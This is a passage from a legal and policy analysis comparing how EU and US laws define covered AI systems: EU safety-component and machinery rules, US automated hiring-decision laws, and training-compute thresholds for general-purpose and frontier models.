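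The 2026 text narrowed "safety component" mainly by defining "safety function", a term the old Article 3(14) had left open. Both versions cover a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The European Parliament and Council explained that providers could not tell from the old wording whether their systems qualified, and that a system should not count as a safety component merely because it is part of a regulated product.

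The narrowing is smaller than it first appears, because the test based on failure still applies. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion to save energy does not serve a safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. A system that only plans heating times around the household's habits is not a safety component, since its failure would mean a cold evening or a higher bill. The provider has less control over this test than over intended purpose, because the evidence comes from how the product is built and how it can fail.

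The Commission had published this reading in May, while the old definition was still in force. It described a safety function in almost the same words that the legislators later adopted. Much of the amendment therefore turned a non-binding interpretation into law. Manufacturers gained certainty, but the expected classification of most smart thermostats and washing machines did not change.

The new wording also leaves unclear how to treat a convenience feature whose failure could flood a building without hurting anyone. The definition in Article 3(14) mentions property, but Article 6(1b), the exception for convenience features whose failure would endanger "health and safety", does not.

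Under another amendment, an outside assessment no longer counts towards a device's high-risk status if the device needs it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This removes some products from the high-risk category regardless of what their AI does. The change mostly affects connected devices, which often come under EU radio law.

### Machinery leaves the directly applicable rules

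The largest change of status came when the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and legislators rely on each sector's own law to include equivalent requirements.

One of the Commission's examples is a camera system that detects a person entering a robot's work area and stops the robot. Such a system can still be high-risk under the Act, because Article 6(1) continues to apply to Section B, but that classification no longer makes it subject to the Act's requirements. Its requirements must come from the Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission has to add health and safety requirements for AI to that regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The European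 Parliament and Council cited the overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of the machinery sector, and the contribution AI can make to better machines. They also required a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

People who work beside these machines have some grounds for objecting. The Omnibus requires the machinery rules to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It does not require them to reflect Article 26, which contains the duties of deployers, including an employer's duty to inform workers and their representatives before subjecting them to a high-risk system at work. The Act therefore no longer requires employers to give this notice for AI that is high-risk only because of its role in a machine, though other labour law may require something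 similar.

If the Commission is late with its delegated acts, AI in machinery could go for some time without the specific requirements that both laws assume will exist, though the general safety rules for machines would still apply. The legislators set a deadline for these acts to avoid such a gap, but the Commission missed its deadline for the classification guidelines by more than three months.

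A milder version of the same change could apply to Section A products. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where the safety laws for these products already give protection equal to or better than the AI Act's, so that the Act's corresponding requirements can be limited. Under the Omnibus, the Commission may not lower the overall level of protection.

### Later dates, and an exemption for existing products

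The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, by sixteen months for Annex III uses (to 2 December 2027) and by a year for AI in regulated products (to 2 August 2028). The legislators blamed missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the European Parliament's researchers, the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

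The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explained that the date of the first sale counts for every later unit of the same type and model. If the Denver company sells one copy of Shortlist in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, in August 2030.

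In practice, few companies leave software unchanged for years, and one that retrains its model on new hiring data will have to argue that the change is not significant. Still, the exemption makes the category predictably under-inclusive, because an old hiring tool can be just as unfair as a new one, and is perhaps more likely to be. The exemption also gives the tool's maker a reason not to redesign it.

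### A ban that looks past the stated purpose

The legislators based one definition in the same law on a different principle. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

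The ban applies to a provider if the system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make that material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. These could include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and acting on reports of abuse. Without this second condition, the ban would cover apps that advertise this function but miss a general image generator whose maker never mentions it, even though users can produce such pictures in seconds.

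For people who use such systems, the ban still depends only on purpose. Someone who edits holiday photographs using an image generator with poor safeguards breaks no rule, even if the generator's provider does. The ban does cover a user who gets around good safeguards to make a fake nude of a colleague, though the provider may have done nothing wrong.

Foreseeability works better for this prohibition than it would for the high-risk list. The forbidden output is narrow, a tester can check whether a system produces it, and a provider can block it and still sell the product. But almost any capable chatbot can foreseeably be used to rank job applicants. If that alone made a system high-risk, most general assistants would qualify, and their providers could avoid the classification only by making them refuse an ordinary office task that many customers want.

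This approach makes it harder to know whether a system is banned, because the definition depends partly on how well the provider has met its duty to safeguard the system. The legislators measure adequate safeguards against the state of the art, which will change. They also expect providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A provider therefore has to test what its system will produce, and test again when users find a way around the safeguards, because its own promotional material can't settle whether the system is banned.

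## Automated decision laws: how much human involvement takes a tool out of coverage

The EU AI Act classifies a hiring tool by its intended purpose, and a human reviewer does not change that classification. Several American laws apply depending on how the employer uses the tool, and cover it only if the software replaces a human decision or contributes enough to one. A reviewer can therefore take the tool out of coverage, but usually only the employer knows what that reviewer actually does.

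### New York City's definition

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates ten business days before using it. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, racial or ethnic group by the rate for the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio", for which the law sets no minimum. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84.

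The New York City statute, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read broadly, "substantially assist" could include most scores that a recruiter takes seriously. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed the phrase to three situations: the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

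If a New York bank buys Shortlist and interviews the twenty people with the highest scores, Local Law 144 applies because the bank relies solely on the score at that stage. The law applies even though people choose whom to hire, because the rule expressly includes early screening. If the bank instead averages each score with a recruiter's rating, giving the two equal weight, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. The bank can then stop the audits unless it also uses the score to overrule its recruiters.

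The weight test can exclude a score that carries more weight than one it covers. A score that counts for 50 percent alongside one equal factor is outside the law, while a score that counts for 34 percent alongside two factors of 33 percent each is inside. Formal weights also don't measure influence very well. If recruiters rate nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10 and Shortlist's scores run from 1 to 10, the software will largely determine the ranking even if the two are weighted equally.

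Employers apply these tests themselves, and no authority has to approve the result, which leaves them room to avoid coverage. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers fall outside the city's law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. The state bills it describes would have closed that gap.

### Why silence proves nothing

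In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the audits and candidate notices that the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Most of the employers were firms that recruit Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

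The roughly 95 percent of employers whose documents were missing were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might use one without having heard of the law, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it prefers not to publish, send its notices by email, or have posted everything on a page that nobody can find. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell from the website which one applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot treat missing documents as a violation without knowing whether the employer had to produce them.

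It is not known how many of the 267 employers with New York vacancies used a covered tool. If only the 14 that published audits did, then all the covered employers met the audit requirement, but if half of the 267 did, only about one in ten met it.

Employers' replies did little to settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law had at least changed its behaviour. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Some told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That alone does not take them out of coverage, because the law also covers tools whose score outweighs each of the other criteria.

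The published audits are also a poor guide to the rest. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators conventionally start to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then kept the results private. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The study is limited because the students never submitted applications and so could not see notices that arrive only afterwards, but this does not explain why the published ratios look so good.

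### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

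Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The 17 problems therefore show that companies that accepted the law often applied it badly, but they are not evidence about companies that had decided the law did not cover them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know how an employer weighs a score, so it was unlikely to see such evidence. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints. Wright and colleagues understood the law to give the city no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed and rarely used.

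The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. Levine can also issue subpoenas, which could show how recruiters use a score in practice.

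### Colorado replaces "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome, so a system that scored job applicants could be covered even if a recruiter made the final decision.

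That law never took effect. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled it out as excessive, the AI developer xAI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026) sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the challenge (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced the law with a statute on "automated decision-making technology", which applies from 1 January 2027.

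The new statute covers technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the two conditions for this: the output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Under the 2024 law, it was enough that an output could alter the decision, but now it must actually have affected it. The new definition also drops the term "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Seyfarth, it covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce outputs that "make, guide, or assist" decisions about people. It excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

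The duties became lighter too. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* lists impact assessments, risk management policies and reports to the attorney general among the duties removed. The remaining requirements mostly concern documentation, notices, and rights for people who receive an adverse decision. Those rights include "meaningful human review" in certain situations, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). Human involvement can therefore be a remedy for the applicant as well as a possible way for the employer to avoid coverage.

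How easily employers can use that exemption depends on what "de minimis" means, and in August the department proposed two alternative definitions. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", which would bring back the old phrase with a narrower meaning. If a Denver employer gives Shortlist's score a weight of 20 percent and a recruiter's assessment 80 percent, the score would be more than de minimis under the first definition. It might well be de minimis under the second, which allows an exemption when independent factors played a significantly larger role.

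Under both proposals, the department would presume material influence if a score concerns the applicant, the decision-maker sees it before or while deciding, and the outcome is consistent with the score. The employer can rebut this presumption under either proposal. Under the first, it can do so with, among other things, a record showing that the recruiter reached her own judgement before she saw the score. Under the second, the test is whether she reviewed substantial other information, understood it, and had the authority to decide. Passing this test is weaker evidence of independence, because a recruiter can do all of this after the score has shaped her opinion.

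Because the presumption depends on the outcome, the same tool might materially influence one applicant's rejection and not another's. An employer cannot tell in advance which applications will be covered, so a cautious one would treat every scored application as covered.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held its hearing on 26 October, with final rules due before the new year. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow the presumption. The privacy group EPIC and its allies urged stronger rules.

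### California requires replacement

California's automated decision rules, issued under the state's privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". An early California draft covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The last category would have included many scores that a person reviews. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the industry, and Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the final text reflects such concerns.

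Under the final version of California's rules, a technology must "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" to be covered (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). To "substantially replace" it means to use the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the rules also define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so just clicking "approve" on a list of names does not qualify.

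California's final rules limit coverage based on human involvement, but they include many kinds of software. The National Law Review notes that even a spreadsheet can qualify if it replaces human decision-making. A fixed filter that rejects any job applicant with a two-year gap in employment is outside the EU's definition of AI. It is also outside New York City's definition, which requires a computer to help choose the inputs or their weights. California's rules could cover the same filter if nobody reviews the rejections.

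The table applies each test to the same case. A bank's recruiters read every CV together with its Shortlist score, then give the score and their own rating equal weight.

| Law | Words that decide coverage | Does the law cover Shortlist here? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | No, unless the bank uses the score to overrule recruiters |
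| Colorado, 2024 law | "substantial factor" | Yes |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "materially influence" | Probably, at least where the decision matches the score |
| California, early draft | "substantially facilitate" | Probably |
| California, from 2027 | "replace" or "substantially replace" | No, if recruiters understand the score and can depart from it |

### Trivial tools and deferential reviewers

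The argument for a human-involvement test is that nearly every office decision now involves some software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warns that the state's definitions risk "sweeping in a broad range of ordinary business activity". The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wants Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools are outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. Both groups are right that a law should not require paperwork for a spelling checker.

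A law can exempt trivial tools without considering what the human does. New York City excludes software that only transcribes or translates, and Colorado excludes tools that only organise or summarise. These exclusions depend mostly on the software's function, which a vendor can document and an outsider can test. The line can be hard to draw, since an applicant may lose an interview because a summary omitted a qualification. But the exclusions already exempt most of the harmless tools. The human-involvement test mainly adds an exemption for tools that score people while somebody also looks at the application, and those are much harder to call trivial.

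That exemption makes sense only if the other person's judgement is independent. People tend to follow a computer's suggestion even when other evidence points against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The effect varies with the task and the person, so recruiters do not necessarily just repeat the score. But their authority to disagree with it is poor evidence that they do, particularly when they have many applications to process. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, said in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and needed data analytics to process them. Having recruiters record their own view of each applicant before they see a score would protect their independence, but the employer would lose much of the time it bought the tool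 to save.

The test is also weak because it depends on facts inside the employer's organisation. Two companies can use the same model on similar applicants, yet only one will have to audit it. A company can also change its legal position by rewriting an internal procedure, even if its recruiters work as before, so human review may be only nominal.

Colorado's presumption is the best approach among these laws because it puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. New York City could do something similar by requiring employers to write down why a scoring tool is not covered, as EU providers must when they claim an exemption from the high-risk tier. Neither measure helps much unless somebody asks for the evidence, and applicants have no reason to complain if they never learn that software scored them. An employer that has decided the law does not apply to it has no duty under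 that law to tell them.

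## General-purpose and frontier models: categories drawn by training compute

The rules for the most capable AI models depend mainly on how much computation went into training them, which the developer decides before anyone uses the model. By contrast, an American employer can sometimes change a hiring tool's legal status by changing how recruiters use its score.

Lawmakers and regulators have set three thresholds for training compute. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations usually counts as general-purpose, and above 10^25 the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. American state laws set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26.

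### How developers estimate training compute

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. It then spends about twice as many operations working out how to adjust the parameters. This makes about six operations per parameter per token:

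training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a hypothetical model called Heron, which has 405 billion parameters and whose developer trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Heron's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only a little over a third of California's threshold for a frontier model.

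The formula works for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies together the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If Heron's developer used chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieved half that speed, training took about 21 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for eight weeks.

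Providers may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. Heron would stay between the EU and American thresholds even if its estimate were off by that much, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could have a true figure above 10^25.

Besides being measurable in advance, training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that compute is harder to manipulate than either of these measures and tracks performance more closely. EU providers must estimate training compute before the main training run starts, which the Commission considers reasonable because companies have to reserve their chips in advance.

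### Which operations count

The European Commission has providers count training compute differently for its two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider counts nearly all computation that adds to the model's capabilities, including the computation used to produce synthetic training data. If a developer has a model write 100 practice problems and keeps the best 10 for training, the computation used to write all 100 is included.

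Compute used for safety tests does not count toward a model's training compute, nor does compute used for failed experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned. Developers can also exclude the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text.

The most important exclusion concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one. The computation used to train the original model does not count towards the new model's total. Suppose Heron's developer distils it into a model a tenth of the size, using 4 × 10^24 operations in all. The smaller model may do many of Heron's tasks nearly as well, but its total is well below 10^25.

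It is unclear whether this would take the small model out of the upper tier. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation as one reason for reading "model" so broadly. Heron's duties already apply to the small model if it is legally still Heron, whereas a new model would start with its own compute count. The exclusion makes sense for a company that distils somebody else's model, but the guidelines do not settle what happens when a developer distils its own.

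### The 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model without a numerical threshold. Recital 98 comes closest to providing one. It suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should qualify if their developers trained them on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels.

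The Commission turned that suggestion into a compute threshold by estimating the training compute of eight models of around that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission set the threshold at 10^23. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest has 600 million parameters, fewer than Recital 98 suggests, but it exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion.

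The Commission had first proposed a compute threshold a tenth as high, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It raised the threshold after deciding that some models in its earlier sample were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had built them purely for research.

The criterion's second condition is that the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

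A model that meets both conditions is expected to be general-purpose, but judgement can override that expectation. In the Commission's example, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds the compute threshold and generates text, but it is not general-purpose if it only does transcription well. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the output condition. A model that misses the criterion can still "exceptionally" be general-purpose if it is capable across a wide range of tasks. The compute threshold therefore works best for ordinary language models, which are also the easiest to classify. The Stack reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations when the guidelines came out.

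The European Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the official page still listed only the original version in May 2026. However, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

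Providers of openly licensed general-purpose models need not write the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. The exemption also excludes models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open model that crosses 10^25 operations of training compute must write the technical documentation as well as meet the duties of the upper tier.

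### The presumption at 10^25

The AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. When notifying the Commission, the provider can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Useful evidence includes benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished.

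The presumption is hard to rebut. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It must also meet the duties of the upper tier while the Commission considers its case. It can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

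Suppose Heron's developer finished training it this year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025. Heron would therefore be well behind the most heavily trained models, and its developer could submit test scores to show that it was also less capable. The European Commission would take into account that Heron is nearly four times over the threshold. But the Commission also accepts that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability, so the developer could reasonably argue that Heron is not among the most advanced models, which it could not have done for the same model in 2024.

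The Commission can also *designate* a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as part of the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision, which *Legal Considerations* describes as a mixture of technical inputs, such as the number of parameters and the quality of the data, and other evidence, such as benchmark scores and the number of users. The provider of a designated model has to comply from the day it learns of the decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

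The Commission can correct the compute threshold's errors by accepting a rebuttal for a harmless model above it or designating a dangerous model below it. In both cases, however, the Commission still compares the model with the most advanced ones, and critics think this is the wrong comparison.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026) that systemic risk in finance means one failure can spread through the whole system, so the connections between institutions matter more than the properties of any one of them. By analogy, a modest model built into critical infrastructure could be a systemic risk, while a huge model that hardly anyone uses might not be. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closer to this idea because it selects the largest platforms by reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly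 users in the Union.

This is a good criticism of the term "systemic risk". It is a weaker criticism of the compute threshold, because many of the dangers the upper tier is meant to address, such as help with making weapons, come from what a model can do, and one user might be enough to cause a disaster. But as Hacker and colleagues argue, biased or false outputs can cause widespread harm even when they don't come from the most advanced models. The high-risk rules cover some of those harms by regulating particular uses, though they do not address the combined effect of thousands of employers relying on the same model.

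### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, so training after release adds to its compute total. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 operations crosses the systemic-risk threshold if its provider later adds 2 × 10^24 more. Providers must therefore keep monitoring the total even if their first estimate was well below the threshold.

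A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

For Heron, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so to exceed this threshold the company would have to train Heron on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original number. A law firm that fine-tuned Heron on 10 billion tokens of court judgments would use about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. The firm would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, although it could become the provider of an AI system built on one.

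A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Anyone modifying Heron without knowing its original compute would reach the higher threshold after training on 1.4 trillion tokens. The test may therefore become stricter for a developer's customers when the developer discloses less.

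A modifier that crosses the threshold is mostly responsible only for its own changes. For example, it must document the new training data. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the new model's risks.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use this much compute and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule is weak because a model's risk does not change in proportion to the compute spent modifying it. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests. That could significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is the underlying test, while using far less than a third of the original training compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the company that made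 the change as a provider, but a company that had relied on the published figure would have good grounds for complaint.

### The American line at 10^26

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its 10^26 line only to foundation models, meaning those that a developer trained on broad data, designed for general output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law provides no rebuttable presumption and no power to designate a model below the line. A model could therefore be in the EU's upper tier and have no duties under the California law, as Heron would. Schwab and colleagues used the 10^26 line to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral and Cohere, the best-known French and Canadian developers, fell below it on estimated compute.

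Every developer that SB 53 covers must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, describing such things as the model's intended uses. The heavier duties, such as the risk framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. But its duties apply to a "frontier developer", and a company qualifies only if it used, or intends to use, that much computation itself. Suppose a start-up takes a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. The result still counts as a frontier model, but the start-up is not a frontier developer, so it has no duties under the law.

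For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the EU and California thresholds for modifiers are both 10^26 operations, because the EU threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. The EU threshold is lower than California's for smaller models and higher for larger ones. For example, a company could use 2 × 10^25 operations to modify Heron and become the provider of a model with systemic risk in Europe while remaining outside SB 53.

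New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally treated derived models differently. According to JD Supra, it covered a distilled model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. A developer counted as large if it had spent over $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. Coverage therefore depended on where a model's abilities came from as well as how much training it had received.

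Hochul signed the bill but warned in her memorandum of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the definitions with California's, effective from 1 January 2027. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer mentions distillation. It also limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

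Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the switch from computing costs to revenue narrows the group of developers with the heavier duties. A well-funded new laboratory with few customers could have spent $100 million on training without earning $500 million in a year. According to Maldonado, Illinois SB 315 and a draft federal bill also match California's language.

| Law | Compute line | Size of company | Derived models |
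|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | 10^23, indicative | No minimum | Modifier becomes provider above a third of the original compute |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25, rebuttable; designation possible below it | No minimum | Same one-third test; the modified model stays in the tier |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Later training counts, but a modifier must itself use more than 10^26 |
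| New York RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | 10^26, with a $100 million cost floor | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Distilled models covered above $5 million in compute cost |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Matches California | Matches California |

The matching definitions make compliance easier for developers, who can use one calculation in all three states, but they also mean that the three states miss the same models. A company that distils another developer's frontier model has no duties under the California and New York texts unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that distils its own model remains a frontier developer, but the smaller model may not be a frontier model, in which case the framework and the release report need not cover it. California's legislators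 recognised part of this problem when they wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### A protein model below the line

ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so biologists can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, made the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, free to download for research. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's filtered service.

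Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Commission should give ESM3 that designation. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They did not test these qualitative judgements experimentally, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world danger.

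Their legal argument has two stages, because only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk tier. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which fits Recital 98. It can also generate sequences, predict structures and identify what a protein does, but the Act does not specify whether a "wide range of distinct tasks" can all lie within one science. If ESM3 is general-purpose, the Commission could designate it regardless of the 10^25 compute threshold. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an example of model inputs and outputs, and Recital 110 mentions weapons development among the systemic risks.

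The compute figure in this argument is probably wrong for the smallest model, which matters most because it is free and the easiest for an attacker to copy and run. Qureshi and colleagues state that developers used 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train it on 771 billion tokens, which would put it above the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23. But the standard estimate, 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens, gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, some 160 times less. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, if its developer went through the data more than once. The smallest model would then be far below the EU threshold.

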